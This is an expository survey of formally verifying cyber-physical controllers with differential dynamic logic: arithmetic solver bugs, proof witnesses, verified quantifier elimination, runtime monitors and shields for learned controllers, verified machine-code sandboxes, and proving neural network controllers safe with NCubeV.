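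They found 137 such contradictions. Redlog, a long-established quantifier elimination tool, produced 96 of them, and its developers fixed several bugs as a result. A version from three months later no longer contradicted itself on these problems. The other 41 came from SMT-RAT, which ignored quantifiers without warning in one of its modes. Without its quantifier, "every x is positive" becomes x > 0, and its negation becomes x ≤ 0. Some value of x satisfies each formula, so the solver reports that both the statement and its negation can be true. Another SMT-RAT mode handles quantifiers and did not contradict itself, but it solved only 187 problems, whereas the faulty mode gave 359 answers.

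Scharager and colleagues found no contradictions in Z3 or the Wolfram Engine, the two solvers that KeYmaera X uses, but a few hundred problems can't rule out errors in programs of this size. Testing a formula and its negation also misses a solver that is consistently wrong, such as one that reports a false formula as true and its negation as false. Comparing solvers can catch such errors. In these tests, whenever a solver gave consistent answers for a formula and its negation, it agreed with the others.

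Nobody seems to have reported a dL proof that depended on one of these errors. But the older prover, KeYmaera, listed Redlog among its add-ons, so an affected proof is conceivable there.

In the car example, as we saw earlier, weakening the controller's test to p + Tv ≥ 0 makes the theorem false, and the arithmetic goal becomes false with it. A solver with a bug as small as mixing up ≥ and > might still return "true". The kernel would then certify an envelope that lets the car reach the wall, even though every dL step in the proof was correct.

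### Witnesses that are easy to check

One remedy is to ask the solver for evidence along with its answer. To show that 2x² + 2xy + y² is never negative, for example, it can supply the identity

2x² + 2xy + y² = x² + (x + y)².

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. The checker only has to multiply out the brackets and compare coefficients. It doesn't matter how the solver found the identity, because a wrong one fails this check.

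When the claim has assumptions, the witness combines them. For the car, it is the same weighted average, multiplied by T:

T·(p + tv) = (T − t)·p + t·(p + Tv).

The assumptions make all four factors on the right zero or positive. Since T > 0, T − t and t cannot both be zero, so the right-hand side is positive, and therefore p + tv is too.

Finding a witness is much harder than checking one. The usual method is a numerical search for a matrix with one row for each product of variables that may appear inside the squares. A polynomial of degree 6 in 10 variables needs up to 286 rows. The search works with rounded numbers, which someone then has to convert to exact fractions without breaking the identity. Some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares, and need a multiplier whose degree is not known in advance. Sum-of-squares witnesses apply only to claims about all values of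 the variables, not to formulas that mix "for all" with "there exists".

Version 4.9 of KeYmaera X, released in October 2020, added sum-of-squares solving, and version 4.9.2 added witnesses for real arithmetic that use this solving method. Some arithmetic goals can be checked with these witnesses, but the witnesses do not replace quantifier elimination.

### Quantifier elimination with a correctness proof

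Another remedy is to prove the algorithm itself correct, so that it doesn't have to supply evidence for each answer. Scharager and colleagues did this in Isabelle for virtual substitution, a method that tests a short list of candidate values.

We can use it to look for a counterexample to the car's goal, which would be a time t with 0 ≤ t, t ≤ T and p + tv ≤ 0. If such times exist, they form an interval. Either the interval extends back without limit, or it begins at a point where the two sides of one of the three conditions are equal. This leaves four candidates:

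| Candidate for t | What it would require | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| arbitrarily far below 0 | 0 ≤ t | t is negative |
| 0 | p ≤ 0 | p > 0 by the invariant |
| T | p + Tv ≤ 0 | p + Tv > 0 by the test |
| −p/v, if v ≠ 0 | 0 ≤ −p/v ≤ T | since p > 0, v must be negative, and then p + Tv ≤ 0, which the test excludes |

All four fail, so the car cannot reach the wall during the cycle. With strict inequalities, the interval might not include its starting point, so the method also tests a point just to the right of each root.

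The substitution is "virtual" because some candidates are not expressions that the formula may contain. If x² = 2, for example, one candidate for x is √2. To substitute it into xy² + 2y + 1 = 0, the method writes the equivalent condition y²(2y + 1) ≤ 0 ∧ 2y⁴ = (2y + 1)², which has no square root. The verified method could not go on to eliminate y, because y now appears to the fourth power and the method handles only degrees up to 2 in the variable it eliminates.

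Kosaian, Tan and Platzer (2022) removed this restriction in *A First Complete Algorithm for Real Quantifier Elimination in Isabelle/HOL*. They proved that their algorithm turns any formula of real arithmetic into an equivalent formula without quantifiers.

Their algorithm works with the signs of the polynomials in the formula. A polynomial in x cannot change sign without passing through zero, so one test point in each gap between neighbouring roots is enough to determine the signs there. Let Q be the product of all the polynomials and Q' its derivative. The roots of Q·Q' include every root of the original polynomials and, by Rolle's theorem, at least one point in each gap. The signs beyond the outermost roots follow from the leading terms. If the formula has other variables, the coefficients of x are polynomials in those variables, and the algorithm splits into cases according to the signs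 of the coefficients.

Scharager and colleagues compared their program with other tools on 378 problems, with a limit of 30 seconds per problem. Kosaian and colleagues did not report results on this set, but the last row gives their own description of the algorithm's speed.

| Program | Proved correct | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Verified virtual substitution | yes | 304 of 378 solved |
| Wolfram Engine, virtual substitution only | no | 322 of 378 solved |
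| SMT-RAT, quantifier elimination mode | no | 191 of 378 solved |
| Redlog, Z3 and the full Wolfram Engine | no | almost all solved |
| Complete algorithm, without virtual substitution | yes | hangs on all but the simplest one-variable examples |

The verified program for virtual substitution is close to its commercial counterpart. The complete algorithm is a theoretical advance, which Kosaian and colleagues present as a step towards a usable one. The complete algorithm wastes much of its time on impossible cases, such as y² < 0, and even on the signs of constants. Verified virtual substitution can handle the easier formulas at its usual speed and leave the rest to the complete algorithm.

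Both programs are Standard ML code that Isabelle generated from the verified definitions, so a user has to trust Isabelle's code generator as well as its kernel. KeYmaera X's release notes from version 4.8 to 5.1 do not mention either program as an available arithmetic tool.

A formally verified implementation of cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD) would provide both speed and a proof. Mahboubi implemented CAD in Coq, but as of 2022 only the single-variable version had a complete correctness proof. Kosaian and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's intricacy and the effort formal proofs take. AI models have since written Lean proofs of millions of lines, so the effort may be less of an obstacle now.

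### Asking more than one solver

Cross-checking is the easiest remedy and the only one that already works on nearly all the benchmark problems. Version 5 of KeYmaera X can export its files to Wolfram's format and to SMT-LIB, which Z3 and many other solvers read. A user can then run several solvers on the same formula and on its negation. These checks would have exposed the contradictions in Redlog and SMT-RAT.

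Agreement between solvers is evidence but not proof, because the solvers may share a mistake, or the export may change a formula's meaning before it reaches them. Division needs particular care because solvers treat division by zero differently, and Scharager and colleagues rewrote their main set of problems to avoid it. In the water tank model, the controller's test limits the flow f to at most (m − x)/ε. An engineer can avoid the division by assuming ε > 0 and writing the test as f·ε ≤ m − x.

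Cross-checking also helps least with the hardest formulas, which perhaps only Mathematica can solve. There is no fixed limit on the number of variables, because difficulty also depends on the degrees and the form of the question. A car with constant acceleration a has position p + vt + (a/2)t², which is quadratic in t, so verified virtual substitution can eliminate t. The resulting conditions may have a higher degree in the remaining variables, and a model with several vehicles has many more variables.

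Steering adds a different problem because it involves sine and cosine, which are not polynomials. No algorithm can decide every formula about real numbers once sine is allowed, because sine's evenly spaced zeros can represent the whole numbers, whose arithmetic is undecidable. KeYmaera X 5 defines sine and cosine as solutions of differential equations, so users can prove facts about them with the dL axioms and give the solver only polynomial formulas.

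## How can a proved model constrain a controller while it runs?

The theorem about the car on a line applies to a neural network only if every choice the network makes passes the envelope's test. While the car drives, a controller monitor checks each choice before it reaches the motors. An engineer who wrote the monitor by hand might copy the test wrongly or leave out a condition. ModelPlex, a method that Mitsch and Platzer built into KeYmaera X, derives the monitor from the envelope by a dL proof.

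### Deriving the monitor for the car

A monitor compares two states. The plain variables p, v and t hold the values before the controller decides, and p⁺, v⁺ and t⁺ hold the values afterwards. The envelope permits the decision if it has a run from the earlier state to the later one. dL expresses this with angle brackets, which require at least one run. If we count the clock reset as part of the decision, the formula for the car is

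`⟨v := *; ?(p + T·v > 0); t := 0⟩ (p = p⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)`

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, explains that nobody can prove this formula in advance because p⁺, v⁺ and t⁺ have no values until the controller runs. But KeYmaera X can remove the program from the formula beforehand, starting with the program's last step, so that only arithmetic remains.

1. After `t := 0`, the clock reads 0, so the condition becomes p = p⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ 0 = t⁺.
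2. A test has a run exactly if its condition holds, so `?(p + T·v > 0)` adds p + Tv > 0 to the formula.
3. The assignment `v := *` may give v any value, so "at least one run" becomes "there is a v": ∃v (p + Tv > 0 ∧ p = p⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ 0 = t⁺).
4. The only v that satisfies v = v⁺ is v⁺ itself. Substituting it removes the quantifier.

The result is the monitor that Prebet and colleagues give for this car:

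p⁺ = p ∧ p + Tv⁺ > 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0

The middle condition applies the envelope's test to the speed the controller has chosen. The condition p⁺ = p fails if faulty software overwrites the measured position, and t⁺ = 0 ensures the T-second limit starts at this decision.

If the monitor is true, the envelope could have made the same decision. The safety theorem covers every run of the envelope, so p stays positive until the next decision, as long as the car moves as the plant describes and the next decision comes within T seconds. The invariant then holds again, and the same reasoning applies to the next decision. This is true however the controller chose its number, so the controller can be a neural network or an unchecked program. However, the guarantee covers only the present run, and the network could still propose a forbidden speed a moment later. A separate test called a model monitor checks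 whether the car's motion fits the plant.

Each step in this derivation is an equivalence, so the monitor rejects only speeds that the envelope forbids. For harder models, the proof may need one-way implications. Fulton and Platzer (2018) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* that the monitor may then reject some safe actions, but any action it accepts is still safe. The program that finds the derivation is a tactic, so a bug in it cannot produce a monitor that accepts forbidden actions.

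### Replacing an action or choosing another

The monitor sits between the controller and the actuators and can block the controller's decisions. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares this arrangement to Simplex, an older design for guarding an untrusted controller. Simplex did not come with a proof that its monitor was correct.

When the monitor rejects an action, a sandbox replaces it with a fallback controller's action, such as stopping. This works well with conventional software, which normally proposes a single action. A neural network often assigns probabilities to several actions, and Prebet and colleagues consider it too conservative to discard them all just because the most likely one is unsafe. A shield in the style of Fulton and Platzer's Justified Speculative Control instead takes the most likely action that the monitor accepts.

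Suppose the car is at p = 2 with T = 0.5, and its network gives −5 metres per second a probability of 60%, −3 a probability of 30% and 0 a probability of 10%. The speed −5 fails the test. A sandbox whose fallback is to stop sets the speed to 0, while a shield sets it to −3, which is safe and closer to the network's most probable speed. The shield has to test a list of candidates, so it suits networks that choose among a limited number of actions. A sandbox tests only one action, so it also works when the network can output any number in a range.

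The shield can also operate during training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow, so without a shield it may crash many times before it learns not to. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* proposed a mechanism that corrects the learner's action only if the action would violate a specification in temporal logic, which describes sequences of events. Fulton and Platzer instead derive their restrictions from a dL proof, in which differential equations describe the physics.

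At each step, Fulton and Platzer's algorithm checks whether the last movement fitted the model. If it did, the learner may choose only actions that pass the controller monitor; otherwise, it may choose any action. Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model is accurate, every state the learner reaches during training is safe. To extend the result to the finished policy, the rule for choosing actions that training produces, they require a fallback that is known to be safe.

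### Experiments with cruise control

Fulton and Platzer tested their method on a simulated car that follows another along a straight road. The state is the gap between the cars and the rate at which it changes. At each step the follower can drop back, close in or keep its relative speed. The envelope always permits dropping back, but it permits closing in only if the follower will still have room to avoid a collision at the next decision. The learner used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated future reward for each action in each state.

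After training, they ran each learned policy from all 12,848 starting states in which a safe policy existed. A run could end with the follower crashing, falling so far behind that it lost the lead car, or keeping a steady distance.

| Training steps | Learner | Crash | Fall behind | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | shielded | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | ordinary | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | shielded | 0 | 12,538 | 310 |
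| 10,000 | ordinary | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | shielded | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | ordinary | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The shield prevented every crash, as the theorem predicts, but the shielded policy fell too far behind the lead car from more than 96% of starting states. The paper's text says that shielded learners fall behind less often than unshielded ones, but its table shows them falling behind more than five times as often. Most of the would-be crashes became runs in which the follower dropped too far back. Steady runs were three to seven times as common with the shield, though still under 4% of the total. The unshielded learner is also a weak baseline, since it crashed from four in five starting states even after 100,000 steps.

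Fulton and Platzer then made the simulator depart slightly from the model by shifting the relative position of the cars by −2 units with a probability of 5%. The safety theorem no longer applied, so the shield could not rule out crashes, but it still greatly reduced the number of starting states that led to them. After the three lengths of training, the shielded policies crashed from 3, 7 and 5 starting states, while the ordinary policies crashed from more than 10,500 each time.

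The learner is allowed to choose freely when something unexpected happens because the monitor relies on a model that has just turned out to be wrong. An action that the monitor forbids may then be the best one available. Fulton and Platzer also tested a version that rewards the learner, in these moments, for returning to states that fit the model.

| Probability of a disturbance | Crashes, free choice | Crashes, reward for returning to the model |
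|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

These differences are small, and Fulton and Platzer call their experiments preliminary. A later paper, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), handles inaccurate models more thoroughly, changing the differential equations, the control program and the safety proof together.

### From a dL proof to machine code

A monitor in dL computes with exact real numbers, but a robot's processor does not. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents an automatic pipeline that turns a proved dL model into machine code, with a proof at each step that safety is preserved.

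Their main example is a robot at distance d from an obstacle, with a maximum speed V and at most ε seconds between decisions. The envelope permits any speed up to V if d ≥ εV, and it always permits stopping. The monitor has a branch for each case:

`((d ≥ ε·V ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) ∨ v⁺ = 0) ∧ t⁺ = 0 ∧ d⁺ = d`

It also requires that ε and V are not negative.

VeriPhy generates a sandbox from the model and its proof. The sandbox is itself a hybrid program. In each round it calls the untrusted controller, tests the proposed action, uses the fallback if the test fails, sends the chosen action to the motors and reads the sensors again. It then checks the new readings with a model monitor. KeYmaera X proves this program safe in the same sense as the original model.

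**Proof export.** KeYmaera X writes the sandbox's proof as a proof term, and a separate program rechecks it. Bohrer and colleagues proved in Isabelle that this checker accepts only sound proofs, provided that the arithmetic facts in them are true. The checker does not test those facts, so the doubts about outside solvers remain. To fill some of the gaps in the 2017 formalization, they added about 7,000 lines, including support for systems of differential equations and for more of the sequent calculus. The proofs have around 200,000 steps and would take days to check inside Isabelle, so Bohrer and colleagues translated the checker by hand into HOL4, another general-purpose prover, and compiled it into a standalone program that checked the robot's proof in 6.5 seconds.

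The machine code uses interval arithmetic, storing each real number as a pair of 32-bit integers, a lower and an upper bound. It rounds so that the true value stays between them, and if a calculation overflows, the bound becomes infinite. A comparison can therefore be true, false or unknown. For a top speed V of 25 centimetres per second and a delay ε of 0.22 seconds, εV is 5.5 centimetres. If the distance d is only known to be between 5 and 6 centimetres, the test d ≥ εV is unknown, and the sandbox treats unknown as a failure and stops the robot. Bohrer and colleagues proved in Isabelle that whenever the interval test is true, the test on real numbers is also true.

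The sandbox's loop is written in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler is proved to produce machine code that behaves as the source program does. A separate proof in HOL4 shows that the loop correctly implements the sandbox with interval arithmetic. The loop still has to call outside code to read sensors, run the untrusted controller and drive the motors. The user supplies this code as six functions, and a specification of about 150 lines describes what they should do.

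| Link | What a user still has to trust |
|---|---|
| Sandbox proof in KeYmaera X | the arithmetic solvers |
| Export and recheck | Isabelle's core, the translation to HOL4, the parser that reads the proof term |
| Interval arithmetic | that the true value of each sensed quantity lies within its interval |
| CakeML program | HOL4's core, the specification of the six outside functions, and the user's code for them |
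| Machine code | the compiler's assumptions about the machine, and that the untrusted controller cannot write to the sandbox's memory |

The requirement on memory matters most when a learned controller runs on the same computer as the monitor, because a fault in the controller's software could otherwise overwrite the monitor's data. The interval for a sensor reading is narrower than it should be, because the CakeML program treats every reading as exact. Wider intervals could represent sensor error, but Bohrer and colleagues did not implement them. The sandbox may also run out of memory and exit, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

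They tested the result on a GoPiGo3, a small robot with a laser distance sensor accurate to within 3 centimetres. The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10 to 25 centimetres per second. One controller slowed down correctly and never failed the monitor. A faulty one jumped to full speed near the obstacle. The sandbox overrode it about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres away. If the obstacle moved away, the robot followed it.

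In simulation, Bohrer and colleagues added a malicious obstacle and large sensor disturbances. The sandbox detected both as departures from the model and stopped the robot, but no theorem guarantees that stopping is enough to keep the robot safe when the model is violated. They write that the fallback kept the simulated robot safe, but their plot caption describes collisions caused by the environment. None of these tests used a neural network. The sandbox would treat one as it treated the faulty controller, but if the network often proposed forbidden actions, the fallback would control the robot much of the time.

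The pipeline also produced sandboxes for a train and for a vehicle that controls its acceleration. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes a later version of the approach, rebuilt on hybrid games to make it more robust and to cover more kinds of model.

### What the fallback has to do

An untrusted controller may drive the system to the envelope's limit before the monitor rejects anything, so the fallback must be safe from every state that satisfies the invariant. VeriPhy requires a proof that the fallback's action passes the monitor whenever the invariant holds. For the car on a line, stopping meets this condition, but driving towards the wall at 0.1 metres per second does not, because that speed fails the monitor's test close to the wall.

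The invariant must exclude states from which no fallback can keep the system safe. A train 100 metres from the end of its permitted track has not violated anything, but if it needs 200 metres to stop, no fallback can stop it in time. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) describes such states as apparently safe but doomed by the system's dynamics.

The fallback must also be available. In the model, the envelope must permit at least one action in every state that satisfies the invariant. In the real vehicle, the brakes must work, which Bohrer and colleagues count among the assumptions about the environment. Some systems have no obvious fallback, such as an aircraft in flight, which can't stop the way a car can. Prebet and colleagues give the lack of a fallback as one reason to prove a network safe before it runs rather than constrain it while it runs.

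Finally, the monitor and the fallback must finish in time. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) points out that the system can recover from a bad decision only if the monitor rejects the decision before it has a lasting physical effect. Evaluating a monitor takes little computation because it is a fixed arithmetic formula. On the GoPiGo3, a control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, most of it spent reading the distance sensor. VeriPhy's model monitor reports a violation if a cycle takes longer than ε, but VeriPhy does not prove a limit on the length of a cycle. A fallback that has to search for an escape route would be harder to fit into the cycle than one that brakes.

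### Are shields too conservative?

The shielded follower in the cruise-control experiments was safe but usually lost the lead car. An envelope can contribute to this problem by forbidding actions that are safe even under its own model. Fulton and Platzer's envelope allows the follower to keep its relative speed only if that speed is zero, although keeping it is also safe when the gap is already widening.

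Better envelopes can fix this, and a program can find some of them. In *CESAR*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023) have the engineer supply the possible actions, the differential equations and the safety property, but leave blank the conditions under which each action is allowed. Their program fills in these conditions to permit as much as possible. It treats the problem as a game in which one player picks the actions and an opponent decides how long the motion lasts before the next decision. The ideal invariant consists of all states from which the first player can stay safe forever.

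This game has no limit on its length, so CESAR solves easier versions of it. In the simplest, the first player must pick one action and keep to it. For a train at position p with speed v and braking rate B, which must not pass position e, the action is braking, and the invariant is

e − p > v²/2B.

The train may accelerate at rate A if it will still satisfy this condition after T seconds:

e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B.

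Suppose a train travels at 20 metres per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared, accelerates at 0.5 and decides once a second. It needs 200 metres to stop, and may accelerate only if it has more than about 230 metres left. Kabra and colleagues show that this envelope is optimal, meaning that from any state outside the invariant, no sequence of accelerating and braking is guaranteed to keep the train safe. A shield built from this envelope therefore adds no caution beyond what the model requires.

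Other problems need a fallback that changes its action. In one example, a robot drives through a corridor with a bend and can move only left or down. If the fallback must keep moving in one direction, the envelope covers only the part of the corridor where moving down is safe indefinitely. If the fallback may switch direction once, the envelope also covers the part before the bend, provided the corridor is wider than the distance the robot travels in one control cycle.

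CESAR solved all eight of its benchmark problems in 14 to 49 seconds each, and KeYmaera X then proved every result safe. Six of the eight envelopes were optimal, although Kabra and colleagues tested optimality by hand. The other two problems have differential equations without a convenient solution. All eight problems are small, and because CESAR relies on quantifier elimination, the computation it needs rises steeply with the size of the model.

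Numerical methods can handle systems that are harder to analyze symbolically, but their results need more checking. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) divides the states into cells and tests a finite number of points in each, so the shields it produces are approximate. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) computes an envelope numerically and then proves it symbolically in dL. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) extends symbolic synthesis to problems with an opponent.

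Even an optimal envelope is too cautious if its model assumes worst-case values for conditions the vehicle could measure. Suppose the train might meet a downhill slope that cancels half its braking. Its worst-case stopping distance from 20 metres per second is then 400 metres, and a fixed shield must always allow for that. If measurements show that the slope ahead cancels at most a tenth of the braking, about 222 metres is enough.

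Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, build shields that use such measurements. They prove in dL that the envelope is safe for any correct bound on the unknown quantity, and the shield tightens the bound as data come in. They compare unshielded learners with learners under adaptive and fixed shields. In the table, "return" is the average reward in testing, and the crashes are those of the unshielded learner during training.

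| Task | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield | Crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one fixed hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on varied tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

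No shielded learner crashed in training or testing. The results support the criticism that fixed shields are too conservative, since these shields reduced the return in every task and stopped the bridge-finding robot from learning at all. The adaptive shields recovered between about half and all of the lost return and increased the computing time for training by at most 15%.

In exchange, the guarantee becomes probabilistic. Sensor noise can make a bound wrong, so Feng and colleagues give the learner a safety budget, a limit on the total probability that any bound it relies on is false. The budget was one in a thousand for all of training on the fixed hill, and one in ten million per episode in the other tasks. The risk adds up over episodes, so after 4,000 episodes the limit in those tasks is four in ten thousand. The calculation assumes that the sensor noise has the distribution stated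 in the model.

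## How can a neural network be proved safe before it runs?

A shield checks each of a network's choices while the system runs. If an engineer could show in advance that the network never makes a choice the shield would reject, she could leave the shield out. Analysing the network in advance matters most for systems without a safe fallback, but Prebet and colleagues also recommend it as a diagnostic. It can estimate how often a network acts unsafely and reveal unsafe behaviour that testing misses because of the simulator's limits.

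Teuber and colleagues' method, VerSAILLE, uses the same controller monitor as a shield does, but a network verifier tries to prove before the network runs that the network's output passes the monitor at every state in the invariant. If the verifier succeeds, the dL safety theorem about the envelope also holds for the network, with no time limit.

### Putting the network into the theorem

VerSAILLE starts from a proved formula `φ → [(ctrl; plant)*] ψ`, in which φ describes the possible starting states, ctrl is the envelope and ψ is the safety property. The verifier receives the network and the query

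invariant ∧ ¬monitor

It searches for an input that makes the query true when the monitor's new values, such as v⁺, are the network's outputs. Teuber and colleagues prove that if a sound verifier finds that no such input exists, then

`φ → [(net; plant)*] ψ`

is valid too, where net is a hybrid program that behaves exactly as the network does.

dL has no built-in neural networks, so net has to consist of ordinary assignments and tests. Take the car on a line and a network with a single neuron that computes v = −ReLU(p). The function ReLU(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and many networks apply it at every neuron. With h for the neuron's value, this formula, κ, describes the network:

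∃h (((p ≥ 0 ∧ h = p) ∨ (p < 0 ∧ h = 0)) ∧ v⁺ = −h)

The program is then

`net: v⁺ := *; ?κ; v := v⁺`

The program net picks any number, continues only if that number is the network's output, and makes it the new speed. Teuber and colleagues call such a program the network's nondeterministic mirror. A network has exactly one output for each input, so exactly one number passes the test and net can always continue.

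For a large network, κ would need variables for every neuron, and proving anything about it in KeYmaera X would be infeasible. No such proof is needed, because the verifier works on the network itself and the mirror only gives the final theorem a precise meaning.

The theorem's proof extends the reasoning about a single monitored decision to every control cycle. The invariant holds at the start, and wherever it holds, the network's choice passes the monitor. Each cycle is therefore a possible cycle of the original system and ends with the invariant still true. In refinement logic, the system with the network refines the system with the envelope.

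The theorem applies to many kinds of network, including those with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid σ, whose derivative σ(1 − σ) is a polynomial in σ. It also covers tanh and softmax, which have a similar property. If a network is piecewise polynomial, an algorithm can in principle always decide whether it satisfies the condition. The verifier that Teuber and colleagues built handles only ReLU networks.

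### Two small networks by hand

With T = 0.5, the query for the car is

p > 0 ∧ p + 0.5v⁺ ≤ 0.

For positive p, the network v = −ReLU(p) equals the controller v = −p, which always passes the test because p + 0.5v⁺ = 0.5p. The query therefore has no solution, and the network is safe. If the controller runs exactly every half-second, the car covers half its remaining distance in each cycle. Starting 2 metres from the wall, it moves to 1 metre away, then 0.5, then 0.25, and never reaches the wall.

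Now add a bias of −0.1 to the output, so that v = −ReLU(p) − 0.1. For positive p,

p + 0.5v⁺ = 0.5p − 0.05,

which is positive only if p > 0.1. Every position from just above 0 up to and including 0.1 is a counterexample. A car that starts at 2 metres passes through 0.95, 0.425, 0.1625 and about 0.031. Its first four choices all pass the monitor, and a two-second simulation ends safely. The fifth choice fails the monitor, and the car hits the wall before 2.5 seconds have passed.

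Moving the bias inside the neuron, so that v = −ReLU(p − 0.1), repairs the network. When p ≤ 0.1, the car stands still, which the monitor always permits. When p > 0.1, v is −(p − 0.1), so p + 0.5v⁺ equals 0.5p + 0.05, which is positive.

These calculations are easy because a ReLU network is made of linear pieces. Once we know which neurons are active, the output is a linear formula in the inputs plus a constant. One neuron gives two pieces, but N neurons can give up to 2^N, so a verifier for larger networks has to rule out many pieces without examining each one.

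A counterexample is a state in which the network leaves the envelope. It does not always mean that the car will crash, because the envelope may exclude some safe actions and the network may never bring the car to that state. To show that a network is dangerous, someone has to trace its behaviour from the counterexample to an actual collision.

### Why real monitors are harder

Most network verifiers accept simple queries, in which the user gives one condition on the inputs and another on the outputs, both usually linear (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). For example, one well-known benchmark property requires that a network advising pilots not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The standard query language expresses this property as an interval for each of five measurements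 and a constraint on the output.

The toy car's condition is linear too, so an ordinary verifier can check it. The cruise-control example of Teuber and colleagues already goes beyond that. Let p be the gap to the car in front, s the speed at which the gap is closing, and B the maximum braking. The invariant includes

p ≥ s²/2B,

which means that full braking can still prevent a collision. The envelope lets the follower keep its current relative speed for another cycle only if

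p − Ts > s²/2B.

In the experiments, the braking rate B was 100 and the cycle time T was 0.1. At a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, the follower needs a distance of 3.125 to stop closing in. The gap is still large enough, but after another cycle at the same speed it would be only 2.5, so the follower has to brake now.

Both conditions contain s², so the boundary between permitted and forbidden actions is a curve. The condition for choosing some other acceleration contains squares of the network's output and three alternatives joined by "or". The full monitor is a nested combination of "and" and "or" that mixes inputs with outputs, whereas ordinary verifiers take one block of input conditions and a list of forbidden outputs.

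General-purpose arithmetic solvers accept such formulas but have trouble with the networks. Teuber and colleagues gave the cruise-control problem to six solvers, including Z3 and Mathematica, and none produced an answer within the 12-hour limit.

### How NCubeV finds every counterexample

Their own tool, NCubeV, divides the work between a network verifier and an arithmetic solver. It proceeds in four steps.

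1. **Add linear bounds.** NCubeV surrounds each curved condition with linear ones. With B = 100, for example, a gap of at least 12.5 is certainly enough for closing speeds up to 50, and a gap of at least 50 is enough for speeds up to 100. These bounds are crude, since a closing speed of 25 needs only 3.125. NCubeV therefore keeps the exact condition for later.
2. **Divide the inputs.** It cuts the input space into regions that do not overlap and lists the forbidden outputs for each region. Every region then gives a question of the kind an ordinary verifier accepts.
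3. **Run the verifier.** A verifier called nnenum finds all the linear pieces of the network that reach a forbidden output in some region.
4. **Discard false alarms.** Some of these counterexamples exist only because the linear bounds are crude. On each piece the network is a single linear formula, like −p − 0.1 in the example above. NCubeV substitutes this formula into the exact conditions and asks Z3 whether any point on the piece really violates them.

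Expanding the nested "and" and "or" conditions of a large monitor directly would produce too many combinations to check. In one aircraft problem, 39 trillion combinations of linear conditions fit the monitor's logical structure, although no numbers satisfy most of them. Dividing the inputs first reduced the problem to about 19,000 questions for the verifier.

The last step makes the method complete. Teuber and colleagues prove that, for networks built from linear pieces, with inputs and outputs in fixed ranges, the algorithm reports a counterexample exactly when one exists. The proof assumes that the arithmetic solver always gives an answer. In practice the solver may time out, and the region it was examining then remains only potentially unsafe.

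Dividing the work this way also limits the running time. Quantifier elimination can take time doubly exponential in the number of variables, and encoding the whole network as a formula would add variables for every neuron. NCubeV's exact formulas contain only the network's inputs as variables, because the linear formula for each piece already accounts for the neurons. The worst-case running time is still exponential in the number of neurons, but not doubly exponential.

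### Cruise control and an airship

Teuber and colleagues trained a cruise-control network with four layers of 64 ReLUs each. NCubeV took 87 seconds to find that the network was unsafe and to list every region where it left the envelope, about 3% of the inputs in total. The team then started simulations in these regions and found a crash that followed from a wrong decision near a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, close to the state worked out above.

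To improve the network, a second round of training started about 13% of its runs inside the counterexample regions. After two such rounds, NCubeV took 124 seconds to prove the network safe everywhere except in a small set of states with gaps up to 0.08 and relative speeds close to zero. An emergency braking controller can cover those states, so the engineer needs a runtime check only for them.

The guarantee has no time limit, but it covers only gaps from 0 to 100 and relative speeds from −200 to 200. To justify these limits, Teuber and colleagues add a test, `?R`, to the plant, where R is the condition that every variable is within its range. As with any test in dL, a run that fails it does not count. If the follower drops more than 100 behind, the theorem no longer covers the trip, and the car might later come back into range too fast to stop. If the units were metres and seconds, the maximum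 braking of 100 would be about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the result demonstrates the method rather than describing a particular car.

In another experiment, a network steered a Zeppelin around obstacles in turbulent wind. After 1.4 million training steps, it flew 30,000 steps in simulation without a crash. NCubeV then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The analysis took 4.1 hours and confirmed 72 regions with real counterexamples. The simulator had drawn each gust from a uniform distribution, which almost never produces the particular sequences of gusts that lead to these failures. The dL model allows every sequence of gusts within its limits, so the proof attempt exposed the failures.

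### Aircraft collision avoidance

dL proofs about collision avoidance are older than VerSAILLE. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed a system called ACAS X, which advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its advisories come from large precomputed tables. Engineers rarely design industrial systems with verification in mind, as *Formal verification of ACAS X, an industrial airborne collision avoidance system* points out, and it would be very hard to prove anything about the tables directly.

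Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, instead worked out the positions and speeds at which each advisory is safe, and proved the result with a hybrid systems prover. They could then compare the advisories that ACAS X gives with these safe regions, without needing a theorem about how the tables were made. In some cases, ACAS X recommended a manoeuvre where it was not provably safe.

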